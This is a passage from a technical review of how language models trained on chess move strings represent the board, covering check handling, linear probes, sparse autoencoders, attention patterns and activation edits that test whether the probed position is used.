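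Changing how the models pick their moves provides a stronger reply. The look-ahead opponent assumes that the model always plays its most probable continuation, but the researchers also let the models sample each token from the four most probable ones. The opponent still beat the random-game model in 96% of games, and its success against the Lichess model rose from 39% to 65%. If it had only been finding isolated positions where an illegal move was narrowly the most probable, sampling would often have led the model to play a legal move instead. The researchers conclude that the opponent finds whole regions where the model's knowledge has gaps.

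Errors in unusual positions don't show how a model will behave in a typical game. They are still evidence about whether it has learned the rules, because a player who knows how a bishop moves knows it in unusual positions too. The random-opening test is the most informative because it produces frequent errors without any search.

### Meeting check for the first time

Another way to test whether a model has learned general rules is to leave a whole type of situation out of its training games. Check is a good candidate because even general-purpose chatbots have trouble with it. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested several chatbots on boards with randomly placed pieces. The side to move was in check in 54% of the positions, and these positions accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves, depending on the model.

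In the November 2026 paper cited above for its results on replies to check, Marosi and Antal also trained models only on Lichess games without any checks. These games make up 9.1% of the total and average 43 moves, compared with 70 for the rest. They contain no checkmates, since every checkmate is a check. They still give indirect evidence about the king's safety, because no king moves onto an attacked square and no pinned piece leaves the line of attack.

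The researchers then cut off 1,704 held-out games at the first check and examined the models' predicted replies. To test whether a model recognises a move that answers the check, they compared pairs of moves by the same piece, one legal and one illegal. Suppose a black rook on e8 attacks a white king on e1 along an open file, and White has a bishop on f1. Moving the bishop to e2 blocks the check, while moving it to d3 is a normal bishop move but leaves the king under attack. The score is the share of pairs in which the model rates the legal move higher, averaged over games. The main version of the test left out king moves, captures, promotions and moves that give check, so the legal move in each pair was always a block.

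The no-check model with 9.7 million parameters scored 0.772 on this test, where guessing would give 0.5. Ranking moves by how often they occur in the training stream scored 0.561, so move frequency explains only a little of the result. A model of the same size trained on all games scored 0.963. Increasing the no-check model to 163 million parameters raised its score to 0.825.

In a harder test, the researchers paired positions in which the same piece on the same square has the same two moves available. One of the two moves is illegal in each position because it leaves the king attacked, but not the same one. A pair counts only if the model prefers the legal move in both positions, so a ranking that ignores the board scores zero. The 9.7-million-parameter no-check model scored 65% and the largest 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained on all games. The no-check models must therefore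 be using the position, not just favoring certain moves.

At the first check, the smallest no-check model put only 45% of its probability on legal moves, compared with 85% for the model trained on all games. The largest no-check model reached 52%. These models had learned something about which moves protect a king, but they often did not treat protecting it as compulsory. Each size had a single training run, so small differences between sizes mean little.

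Some of this partial knowledge seems to come from positions where a careless move would expose the king. In models that were given checks as input but not trained on the replies, Marosi and Antal estimated how much the rest of the training data contributed to handling check. Excluding those positions from training as well cut the contribution by 63%. Excluding random groups of positions instead cut it by 33% or 19%, depending on the size of the group.

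The knowledge remained patchy when the researchers supplied the missing examples. Training the smallest no-check model on replies to knight checks did not teach it to block. Training it on 3,072 positions where blocking was the only legal reply raised its legal mass in other such positions from 0.39 to 0.89, but left it at about 0.55 on knight checks.

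## Can the position be read from the model's activations?

The position can mostly be read from the model's activations. A simple classifier that receives only the activations of the 16-layer Chess-GPT correctly identifies the contents of 99.6% of squares. Similar classifiers on two later sets of models reach between 95% and 97%. However, even a small error rate per square adds up over a whole board, and some squares are much easier to classify than others.

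### A probe for one square

The usual tool is a linear probe. It takes the residual stream at one token after one layer, which in Chess-GPT is a vector of 512 numbers, and computes 13 weighted sums of those numbers. Each sum is the score for one thing the square might hold: nothing, or one of the six piece types in either colour. In Karvonen's notation, the probe for square $i$ at layer $l$ is

$$P_{i,l} = \mathrm{softmax}(A_l W_{i,l})$$

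where $A_l$ is the activation vector, $W_{i,l}$ is a matrix of 512 by 13 weights, and $P_{i,l}$ holds the 13 probabilities. Each column of the matrix is a direction in the space of activations. If the column for "pawn" in the e4 probe gives a high score, the activation vector points strongly along that direction, and the probe reports a pawn on e4.

The language model's weights stay fixed during the probe's training. A chess program replays each game to find the true contents of every square, and training adjusts $W$ to raise the probability of the correct class. Karvonen trained the probes with five passes over 10,000 games that the model had never seen, then tested the probes on another 10,000. Every square has its own matrix, so a full set for one layer contains 425,984 weights.

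Researchers use a linear probe, which is deliberately weak because it can only take weighted sums of the activations. No weighted sum of the moves in a game gives the position, so if the probe can recover it, the network must have done most of the computation. A more powerful classifier could learn some of the rules itself, which would make its success harder to interpret. A successful linear probe shows only that the activations contain the position. To find out whether the network uses this information, researchers edit the activations and check whether the predicted moves change.

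A probe also needs a baseline, because some squares are easy to guess. Karvonen trained the same probes on networks of the same design with random weights, and they got 74.7% of squares right with 16 layers and 75.0% with 8. A random network still carries traces of recent characters and of how far the game has gone, which is enough to guess many squares.

### Mine and yours

Linear probes on Othello-GPT are much more accurate with the relative labels "mine" and "yours" than with the absolute labels "black" and "white". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, linear probes with absolute labels got at most 75% of squares right, while a small nonlinear network reached 98.7%. With relative labels, where "mine" refers to the player about to move, linear probes reached 99.6%. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*,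 Nanda attributes this to the model playing both sides, since relative labels let the same computation find a move for either player.

A short calculation shows why the choice matters so much. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a piece belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ if White is to move and $-1$ if Black is. The piece is white exactly when $m$ and $t$ are equal. Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$ as separate directions. A linear probe for "white" can then only compute a sum $am + bt + c$, which has to be positive in two cases and negative in the other two:

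- $m = t = 1$ and $m = t = -1$ should both give a positive score. Adding the two scores gives $2c$, so $c$ must be positive.
- $m = 1, t = -1$ and $m = -1, t = 1$ should both give a negative score. Adding these also gives $2c$, so $c$ must be negative.

No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A nonlinear probe can multiply $m$ by $t$, which explains why it succeeded with the absolute labels.

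The problem disappears if a probe only sees positions with the same player to move, because "mine" then always refers to the same colour. Karvonen therefore trained one set of 64 probes for White's turns and another for Black's. Full stops are good places to probe on White's turns because each one follows a move number, after Black has finished a move and before White starts the next. At some other characters, linear probes find little information about the board.

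Davis and colleagues used a model that reads UCI and divided each full turn into five phases: White's starting square, White's destination, Black's starting square, Black's destination, and promotion. They trained a separate probe for each phase. They labeled pieces "White" and "Black" instead of "mine" and "yours" because, they argued, the two sides follow very different strategies in chess. But each of the first four phases belongs to one player, so the two kinds of label are interchangeable within each of them. Their results therefore don't show which kind fits the network better.

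Balogh and Jelasity incidentally tested absolute colour labels. They used a single probe for both players' moves and still read 97.0% of squares correctly in their Lichess next-token model. This seems to conflict with *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, which describes linear probes on Chess-GPT as unsuccessful with white and black labels. One likely reason their probe succeeded is that a chess piece's location is strong evidence of its colour, which is not true of an Othello disc. A pawn on e2 must be white, and a rook on a8 is usually black. A probe with separate weights for each square can use this without combining ownership and turn. The model may also represent absolute colour directly, since it reads different notation and has more layers than the smaller Chess-GPT.

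### Accuracy by layer and by model

The table gives the best result for each Chess-GPT model and for the model of Davis and colleagues. Balogh and Jelasity tested only the last layer.

| Model | Layer | Squares correct (%) | Average wrong squares per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, 16 layers | 12 | 99.6 | 0.3 |
| Karvonen, 8 layers | 6 | 99.1 | 0.6 |
| Davis and colleagues, 12 layers | 7 and 8 | 95 | 3.2 |
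| Balogh and Jelasity, Lichess games | 12 of 12 | 97.0 | 1.9 |
| Balogh and Jelasity, 10 million random games | 12 of 12 | 95.5 | 2.9 |

The position becomes readable gradually across the layers. In the model of Davis and colleagues, a probe on the initial token vectors, before any layer has run, gets 78% of squares right. Accuracy rises to 90% after layer 3 and 95% after layer 6, then falls to 93% or 94% in the last four layers. In both Chess-GPT models, accuracy peaks about three quarters of the way through. The 16-layer model takes twice as many layers as the 8-layer one to reach a similar accuracy, although Karvonen expected an efficient network to work out the board as early as possible and then use it to choose a move. Accuracy probably declines after the peak because the last layers devote more of the residual stream to the coming move. If so, a probe could read more from the middle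 layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks than their figures show.

The choice of positions probably explains much of the gap between 95% and 99.6%. Davis and colleagues took their activations from the last five tokens of each game, when the pieces are most scattered and the position depends on the longest run of moves. Some of those tokens also fall halfway through a move. Karvonen probed the board at every turn, including the opening, when most pieces are still on their starting squares. Karvonen also had more examples for each probe, roughly 350,000 positions if the games were of typical Lichess length, compared with about 120,000 for Davis and colleagues. Because of these differences, the two models cannot be ranked directly.

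The effect of training data is clearer across Balogh and Jelasity's models. Their probes read 84.2% of squares correctly in the model trained on 500,000 random games, 91.8% with 2 million and 95.5% with 10 million. Unlike in Othello, training on human games does not make the board harder to read, and the probes do slightly better on the Lichess model than on the model trained on 10 million random games. This may reflect the positions more than the models, since the random games are longer (97 moves on average, against 70) and leave the pieces in less predictable places.

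### From squares to whole boards

The share of whole boards that a probe gets right matters too, but Karvonen reports only the share of squares. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy would read all 64 squares correctly with probability

$$0.996^{64} \approx 0.77$$

The same calculation gives 56% for the 8-layer model's 99.1% and about 4% for an accuracy of 95%.

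Errors are unlikely to be independent. If a probe places a knight on its old square instead of its new one, it gets two squares wrong, and long or unusual games probably produce several errors together. Clustered errors leave more boards fully correct than independent errors would. If all errors came in pairs, for example, about 88% of boards would be fully correct.

At 99.6% accuracy per square, a board has 0.256 wrong squares on average. Every board with an error has at least one wrong square, so at most 25.6% of boards contain errors and at least 74% are fully correct, however the errors are distributed. At 95% accuracy, the average is 3.2 wrong squares per board, and this argument can't guarantee that any board is fully correct.

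Reading all 64 squares correctly would still not give the full state of the game. *Chess-World-Model* scores a prediction as correct only if all 75 labels are right: the 64 squares, plus 11 for the side to move, castling rights, en passant and the move counters. Its networks learn to predict these labels directly, so its scores are not comparable with those of probes, but a similar all-or-nothing measure would make probe results easier to judge.

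### Empty squares and pieces that have not moved

At least half the board is empty at every point in a game, so a probe that defaults to "empty" on uncertain squares will score well. Balogh and Jelasity found this bias in their probes, so they also measured piece accuracy, which counts only squares that hold a piece or that the probe predicts hold one. For the Lichess next-token model, piece accuracy is 91.8%, compared with 97.0% accuracy over all squares.

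Every error is on a square that holds a piece or is wrongly predicted to hold one, and piece accuracy counts all of these squares. Error rates of 3.0% over all 64 squares and 8.2% over the counted squares therefore imply that about 24 squares are counted. The other 40 are empty and correctly predicted to be empty. A typical board has roughly 24 pieces, so the two figures are consistent. If Karvonen's test positions were about as crowded, 99.6% accuracy over all squares would correspond to a piece accuracy of about 99%.

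Balogh and Jelasity's probes identify pieces less accurately as games go on, but their overall accuracy stays high because more squares are empty. Giving occupied squares 2 to 20 times as much weight in training raised piece accuracy only slightly, so the errors do not come simply from a bias toward the most common answer.

Training the probe and the network together, which lets the network's weights adjust to make the position readable, removed nearly all of the errors. Accuracy on the large training sets was practically 100%, even with absolute colours. The last layer can evidently represent the complete board linearly, but next-token training alone does not make it do so.

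Karvonen checked for the same problem with the F1 score, which combines two quantities for each class. Precision $p$ is the share of squares labelled "knight", say, that really hold a knight, and recall $r$ is the share of real knights that the probe finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

A probe that never predicted a king would still be right on 62 of 64 squares, but its F1 score for kings would be 0. When probes read the 16-layer model's activations after layer 12, their F1 scores are high for every piece.

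| Piece | Player to move | Opponent | Player to move, untrained network | Opponent, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.631 | 0.602 |
| Knight | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.499 | 0.473 |
| Bishop | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| Rook | 0.995 | 0.987 | 0.646 | 0.647 |
| Queen | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.570 | 0.576 |
| King | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.644 | 0.667 |

For empty squares the scores are 0.997 and, in the untrained network, 0.818. The 8-layer model's weakest score is 0.973, for the opponent's rooks.

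The untrained columns show a second way a probe can score well easily, which is to place unmoved pieces using only how far the game has progressed. Scores in those columns are lowest for knights and bishops, which usually leave their starting squares early, and higher for kings, rooks and pawns, which often stay put.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* measured how much easy squares can raise these scores. After the first layer of Chess-GPT, where linear probes find very little about the board, its method for reconstructing the position had an F1 score of 0.52. Leaving out pieces on their starting squares lowered the score to 0.01. For linear probes on the sixth layer, leaving out both those pieces and the empty squares lowered F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98. Chess-GPT's high probe scores therefore do not depend on the easy squares, though the scores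 of weaker readings can.

### Reading the board without labels

A linear probe can find only what a researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a large stock of fixed directions $d_i$, called features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector and the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at once. This is meant to make each feature correspond to one understandable fact.

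Chess can test that hope, because the facts about a position are known. The team behind *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* trained more than 500 autoencoders on the chess model, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features, and scored them in two ways:

- Coverage takes each possible fact, such as "white knight on f3", finds the single feature that best signals it, and records that feature's F1 score. It then averages these over all 768 combinations of piece and square.
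- Board reconstruction first collects the features that are at least 95% precise for some fact. It then builds a board by marking a fact as true whenever one of its features is active, and computes the F1 score of the result, ignoring empty squares.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Best autoencoder, Chess-GPT | 0.48 | 0.85 |
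| Linear probe, Chess-GPT | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A second comparison in the same paper, covering 15 kinds of property, gives the autoencoders lower scores for the board, 0.41 and 0.67.

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many features respond to combinations of pieces. Suppose a feature is active only when White has both a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. Whenever it is active, there is a knight on f3, so it helps reconstruct the board. But if it is active in only 30% of the positions with a knight there, its F1 score for detecting that knight is 0.46.

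One feature responds to a knight on e2 when Black is to move and to a knight on e7 when White is to move. The team interprets it as a feature for an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back row. If that is right, the network sometimes represents the board from the perspective of the player to move, mirroring the rows as well as the colours.

Davis and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on each layer of their model, then fitted linear probes to the features instead of the raw activations. The best feature probe, at layer 10, classified 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for probes on the raw activations. In the first five layers, the feature probes did no better than the 78% available from the initial token vectors.

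The researchers suggest that the autoencoders do poorly mainly because nothing in their training encourages features to match chess concepts, and not because sparsity loses information. That reasonably explains why the features are bad tools for editing a position, but it explains the lower reading accuracy less well. The rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear probe on the features can in principle do anything that a linear probe on the rebuilt vector can. So either the autoencoder has lost some of the information about the board, or the probe's training did not find it. The rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the originals (1 means the same direction), but the small missing part could still matter for many squares.

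### "White" plus "pawn"

The 13 classes of a probe hide an obvious structure, since a white pawn is both white and a pawn. Davis and colleagues tested whether their network reflects this. They trained one extra probe to predict only the colour on each square and another to predict only the piece type. They then compared the directions and found that

$$W_{\text{white pawn}} \approx W_{\text{white}} + W_{\text{pawn}}$$

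and likewise for the other eleven combinations. Of all the sums of a colour direction and a type direction, the one most similar to each combined direction was always the matching pair. Such a network could describe twelve kinds of piece with eight directions per square, two for colour and six for type.

The matching pattern alone is weaker evidence than it looks. If the twelve piece directions were orthogonal, and the "white" direction were the average of the six white ones and "pawn" the average of the two pawn ones, "white" plus "pawn" would still resemble "white pawn" (cosine similarity 0.73) more than "black" plus "pawn" would (0.55), because "white pawn" is part of both averages. The evidence for the finding is how close the similarity is to 1. A stricter test would leave out one combination, such as the white queen, and predict its direction from the rest.

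Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a comparable structure into the probe itself. They worked with Othello-GPT, where the two ingredients are the square and the colour of the disc. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label (mine, yours or empty), and computes a matrix $B$ from the activations. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

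$$r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

An ordinary linear probe can use unrelated directions for each of its 192 combinations of square and label. The structured probe must use the same three label vectors on every square, yet it reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many weights. When its square vectors were full size, the ordinary probe's directions could also be recovered almost exactly from its weights. The separate directions that linear probes find in Othello-GPT therefore seem to be parts of one shared scheme. A chess version would need three components (square, colour and piece type) and would test the sum of directions more strictly than the comparison above.

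### Check, castling rights and legal moves

Researchers have also probed a move-string model for facts about the rules. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* trained linear probes on Chess-GPT's sixth layer for 14 properties besides piece placement, some taken from earlier work on AlphaZero, which receives the board as input. The table shows F1 scores for the properties most closely related to legality, with the same probes on an untrained network for comparison.

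| Property | Chess-GPT | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The player to move still has castling rights | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Squares the opponent attacks | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Squares the player to move can legally reach | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Two pieces of one type can reach the same square | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| A piece is pinned to its king | 0.67 | 0.00 |

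The perfect score for check is less impressive than it seems, because the network only has to carry PGN's "+" sign forward a few characters to the next full stop. Several autoencoder features do the same, and *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check* examines 30 that signal check perfectly. For castling rights, an untrained network already reaches 0.89, because players tend to lose these rights as the game goes on and castling has its own notation. En passant is the strongest result of the three, because it depends on both the last move and the placement of the pawns, and the untrained network scores 0.

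The probe for legal moves labels each square by whether the player to move can legally move a piece there. It doesn't identify which piece, and the study has no probe for whether a complete move, from one square to another, is legal. Its score of 0.92 is well above the baseline of 0.65 but well below the score for the pieces themselves.

Pins are the most puzzling case, because a model that often moved pinned pieces would often play illegal moves, and Chess-GPT rarely does. The researchers conclude that the model probably does not represent pins linearly, but that more experiments are needed to tell whether it represents them at all. The probe may also read the activations too early. At the full stop, the model has not yet written which piece will move, so it may not check for a pin until it has started writing a particular piece's move. A probe placed after the piece's letter, such as the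 "N" in "Nf3", could test this.

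## How does the network work out the position from the moves?

A person can find the position by playing through the moves on a board. A transformer has no board to update, so it has to work out the position by combining information from earlier tokens. Researchers only partly understand how it does this.

### The rule for UCI

An ordinary chess program keeps a board and changes it after every move. Let $b_t(s)$ be the contents of square $s$ after $t$ moves. If move $t$ goes from square $u$ to square $v$, then

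$$b_t(v) = b_{t-1}(u), \qquad b_t(u) = \text{empty}$$

and every other square stays the same. Captures need no extra step, because the arriving piece replaces whatever stood on $v$.

A transformer with 12 layers cannot run these updates one after another for a 70-move game, since it has only 12 steps. It can search the record instead. To find the contents of a square:

1. Find the last move that mentions the square. If there is none, the square is as it was at the start of the game.
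2. If that move started from the square, the square is empty.
3. If that move arrived there, the square holds the piece that moved. To identify the piece, take the move's starting square and repeat the search among the earlier moves.

In the game `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 e5d4 f3d4 c6d4`, White advances a pawn to d4, a black pawn captures it, a white knight captures that pawn, and a black knight captures the white knight.

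| Square | Last move that mentions it | Earlier steps | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | None | None | White rook |
| f3 | `f3d4`, as start | None | Empty |
| e4 | `e2e4`, as destination | No earlier mention of e2 | White pawn |
| d4 | `c6d4`, as destination | `b8c6`, then no earlier mention of b8 | Black knight |

Four pieces have stood on d4, but the search needs only the last arrival. The token "d4" is the same whether a piece arrives or leaves, so the network has to use the token's place in the sequence to tell the two apart.

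Each step in tracing a piece back through its moves depends on the step before it. If each layer traced one move, a piece that had moved eight times would take eight layers. A transformer could use fewer layers by storing partial results at earlier tokens. The first layer would link each move to the same piece's previous move, and each later layer would join pairs of existing links, so four layers could cover eight moves. None of the experiments described below tests whether chess models use this shortcut.

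### Moves that break the rule

Three kinds of move change the board in ways that the two squares don't record:

- **Castling.** When White castles with "e1g1", the simple rule leaves the rook on h1 instead of moving it to f1, so it gets two squares wrong. The same text can also describe a queen or rook moving from e1 to g1, so the network has to know which piece was on e1.
- **En passant.** If Black plays "d7d5" and a white pawn replies "e5d6", the black pawn on d5 disappears. The last move to mention d5 is its arrival, so the simple rule leaves it there. The network has to recognise that a pawn moved diagonally to an empty square.
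- **Promotion.** After "a7a8q", tracing the piece on a8 back to its original square gives a pawn, although it is now a queen. The trace has to stop at the promotion token. That token also breaks the alternation of starts and destinations.

The right to castle is easier to find than the position of the castled rook. White keeps the right to castle on the king's side exactly as long as neither e1 nor h1 has appeared in the record, because the first move by the king or the h1 rook includes one of these squares, as does a capture of that rook on h1.

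### What changes in PGN

PGN gives the square a piece moves to, but usually not the square it left. In the game above, the last move is written "Nxd4", so the network can tell that a knight is now on d4 without tracing earlier moves. The knight must have come from c6, because Black's other knight is on g8 and can't reach d4, so c6 is now empty. A network reading PGN therefore needs to know how pieces move just to keep track of the board, while a network reading UCI mostly doesn't.

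*Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) studies a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN and proposes an algorithm by which the model computes the board state.

A network may never learn to compute a fact that the notation supplies directly, as PGN's "+" does for check. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports that when White is in check but the "+" is missing, almost none of the features that normally signal check become active, and the model has nearly a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move that ignores the check. This shows that the model gets much of its information about check from the sign and not from the position. That is to be expected, because in correctly written training games a missing "+" always means that there is no check.

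### Which earlier tokens the heads attend to

Davis and Sukthankar examined the attention heads of the 2021 model, which reads UCI. They ran 1,000 Lichess games through it, each cut to its first 20 tokens, and averaged each of the 144 heads' attention over the games. Many heads followed regular patterns, and they counted the four most common.

| Pattern | What the head attends to | Heads |
|---|---|---|
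| Big Checkers | Whole moves by one side, either the player to move or the opponent | 20 |
| Columns | Only earlier starting squares, or only earlier destinations | 7 |
| Window Pane | One kind of token at one phase of the move, such as White's destinations when predicting White's next destination; otherwise all tokens about equally | 7 |
| Checkers | Earlier starting squares when predicting a start, earlier destinations when predicting a destination | 3 |

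Most of these 37 heads are in the earlier layers. The first layer has one, and the number rises to seven in each of layers 5 and 6. Layer 7 has five and layer 8 has none. The other five are in layer 9, which has four, and layer 10, which has one.

A few rarer attention patterns are also regular. When the model is about to predict a starting square, one head in layer 3 attends to both players' earlier destination squares. Once the model has the starting square, the same head attends only to that square. Two heads in layer 1 attend to the token four places back, which is the start or destination square of the same player's previous move.

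The patterns fit the bookkeeping described above. Telling occupied squares from empty ones requires separating starts from destinations, and separating the two players' moves would help to determine who owns each piece. But the averages can't show whether a head finds the last move to mention a square such as c6, because that move falls at a different place in each game. A head that found it every time would still look diffuse after averaging. Attention weights also show only which tokens a head draws on, not what information it takes from them. Davis and Sukthankar set aside the question of how the model represents the board, and did not switch heads off to see whether its predictions got worse.

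### How early the next move appears

Davis and Sukthankar also measured at which layer the model settles on a move. They applied the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional score for every token at each layer.

In one example, the record ends with "c1", and the model has to choose a destination for the bishop there. After the first layer, the highest score is still on c1. The model's final choice, e3, already stands out after layer 2.

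Across the 1,000 games, the scores computed before any layer has run are nearly perpendicular to the final ones. By layer 9 of 12, the median cosine similarity to the final scores is 92%, but the model's top choice usually emerges only in the last three layers. The similarity covers the whole vocabulary, so two sets of scores can be nearly the same for the many unsuitable squares and still rank the best two differently.

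They therefore added a measure that gives credit for near misses. It divides the final probability of the earlier layer's top choice by that of the final top choice. Suppose the model ends with 40% on e3 and 35% on g5, while an earlier layer ranks g5 first. A simple comparison of top choices scores 0, but this measure scores 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. By this standard, the early layers' choices were often good alternatives even when they differed from the final one.

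The researchers suggest that the last five layers probably handle long-term strategy, though they say this is inconclusive. The results would fit equally well if those layers chose among a few plausible moves. In a later model with the same design, by Davis and colleagues, probes recover the board most accurately after layers 7 and 8. If the 2021 model is similar, it begins to favour particular moves well before its representation of the board is complete.

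### Different move orders, same position

Players can often reach the same position in several ways. For example, `d2d4 d7d5 c2c4` and `c2c4 d7d5 d2d4` leave the pieces on the same squares. If a network tracks the position, its activations after the two sequences should be similar, even though the tokens are in a different order.

Davis and colleagues tested this on their own model. They took 200,000 move sequences, grouped those that ended with the same piece placement, and kept the groups with at least 10 sequences. They then compared the activations at the last token. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, is

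$$d = \frac{\bar{C} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average cosine similarity within the groups, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity between random pairs. The table shows every third layer. Its third column follows from the other two.

| Layer | Extra similarity, $\bar{C} - \mu$ | Spread of random pairs, $\sigma$ | Effect size, $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
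| 0 (initial token vectors) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 3.61 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 7.01 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 7.60 |

The network's vectors for sequences that reach the same position become more alike with depth, but the effect size exaggerates this trend. Between layers 3 and 12, the extra similarity grows 2.4 times and the effect size 7.4 times, because random pairs also become more uniform. The differences are statistically significant at every layer, even layer 0, where each vector contains only the last token and its place in the sequence, so significance alone is not evidence that the network tracks the board.

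The researchers conclude that the activations do not depend on the path to a position. The test supports a weaker claim, because random pairs are an easy comparison. Positions that at least 10 of the sequences reach must come mostly from the opening, where different routes to a position usually consist of the same moves in another order. A network that recorded only which moves had occurred, not their order, would also score well. A harder test would use sequences that share nearly all their moves but end in different positions, such as `d2d4 d7d5 c2c4` and `d2d4 d7d5 c2c3`. If a network organises its activations by position, its activations for the first sequence should be closer to those for a reordering of the same moves than to those for the second sequence.

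Grouping by piece placement also ignores castling rights and en passant. A network that depended only on the current position would not be ideal for predicting human moves, since earlier moves also reveal the players' skill.

### Cutting off the history

Step 1 of the search requires the whole record. To conclude that the rook is still on a1, the network has to check that a1 appears in no earlier move. Toshniwal and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a version of their model whose attention covered only the last 50 tokens, or 25 moves. Their test positions came after 51 to 100 moves, so at least half of each game lay outside the window. This model did worse than the full one, as did a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps only a fixed-size summary of the earlier ones. The gap was widest with the smallest training sets.

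A network with a limited attention window could still work out the position if the limit applies to each layer separately, because a token can draw on one 50 places back, which has already drawn on tokens further back. But the network would have to learn to pass the position along, whereas full attention gives it direct access to the original moves. Passing the position along is probably harder to learn from a few thousand games.

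The result for recurrent networks no longer holds in general. *Chess-World-Model* compares a transformer with three newer recurrent designs, all trained to output the exact position instead of the next move. The table gives the percentage of positions in held-out human games for which each model got all 75 labels right.

| Parameters | Layers | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
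| About 3 million | 1 | 26.69 | 41.23 | 51.97 | 49.47 |
| About 8 million | 2 | 74.44 | 96.57 | 98.13 | 99.12 |
| 17 to 21 million | 4 | 99.86 | 99.85 | 99.94 | 99.93 |
| 35 to 43 million | 6 | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.99 | 99.96 |

The transformer may be weak at one and two layers because it has to follow chains of moves, and each layer allows only one round of attention. But the networks also get wider as they get deeper, so the table can't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

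The type of recurrent update also matters. These networks multiply their summary by a matrix that depends on the current move. In the simplest variant of SLiCE, this matrix is diagonal, so it can rescale each number in the summary but cannot transfer information from one number to another. A chess move makes that kind of transfer, from the starting square to the destination. On random legal games cut to the lengths of human games, the full version of SLiCE got 5 to 22 percentage points more positions right than the diagonal version, but it also had more parameters.

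The ranking changes again in long games. Random games that run to their natural end average 328 moves, compared with 69 for the human games. On these full-length random games, the largest Mamba-3 network got 81% of positions right, the transformer 73% and Gated DeltaNet 61%, although Gated DeltaNet had scored 98.7% on the shortened random games.

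## Does the model use the position that probes find?

At least some models trained on move strings use the position that probes find. When researchers erase a piece from the activations in a model's middle layers without changing the text of the game, most of the moves the model writes are legal on the altered board. In tests on another set of models, however, the position that a probe read from the last layer had almost no link to the moves the models chose. Both findings can be true, because the models may already have used the position in earlier layers.

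### Why a readable position may go unused

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the position, but not that later layers use it. Probes read most squares correctly even in a randomly initialized Chess-GPT, whose predictions are noise. A trained network could encode the position much more accurately and still predict moves with a shortcut, such as which squares appeared in the last few moves.

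*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, describes testing whether a model uses a representation by changing only that representation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues did this for Othello-GPT. They picked a disc to flip and adjusted the activations at the last token until their probe decoded the disc as flipped. They then took the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 such errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

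A second set of test cases used positions that no legal game can reach. On these, the edit cut errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games contain no such positions, so the model cannot have memorised which moves go with them.

Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe and needed several steps of gradient descent for each edit. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* replaced these steps with a single vector addition to the residual stream. Adding the linear probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc left 0.10 errors on average, and adding the "empty" direction to erase one left 0.02. The chess experiments adopted this simpler method.

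### Removing a pawn from c2

Karvonen tested board edits on Chess-GPT in 5,000 positions, with the same procedure for each:

1. Let the model write its most likely move and note which piece it moves, for example White's pawn from c2 to c3.
2. Take the direction for "my pawn" from the linear probe for c2 and scale it to length 1.
3. Run the model again on the same text, and subtract a multiple of that direction from the residual stream at several layers.
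4. Sample five moves from the edited model and check whether each is legal on a board with nothing on c2.

At each edited layer, the activation vector $x$ becomes

$$x' = x - \alpha\, p_{\text{c2, my pawn}}$$

where $p$ is the probe direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The best results came from $\alpha = 2.0$ at five layers of the 16-layer model and $\alpha = 1.5$ at four layers of the 8-layer one.

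Deleting a random piece would leave most moves legal, so the model would pass the test even if the edit had failed. In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen explains that deleting the piece the model was about to move avoids this problem. This choice also explains the low baseline. Only about 41% of the unedited model's moves are legal on the altered board, because most of its illegal moves use the deleted piece.

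| Model | Legal on the altered board (%) | Legal on the real board (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5 | 99.9 |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0 | 85.4 |
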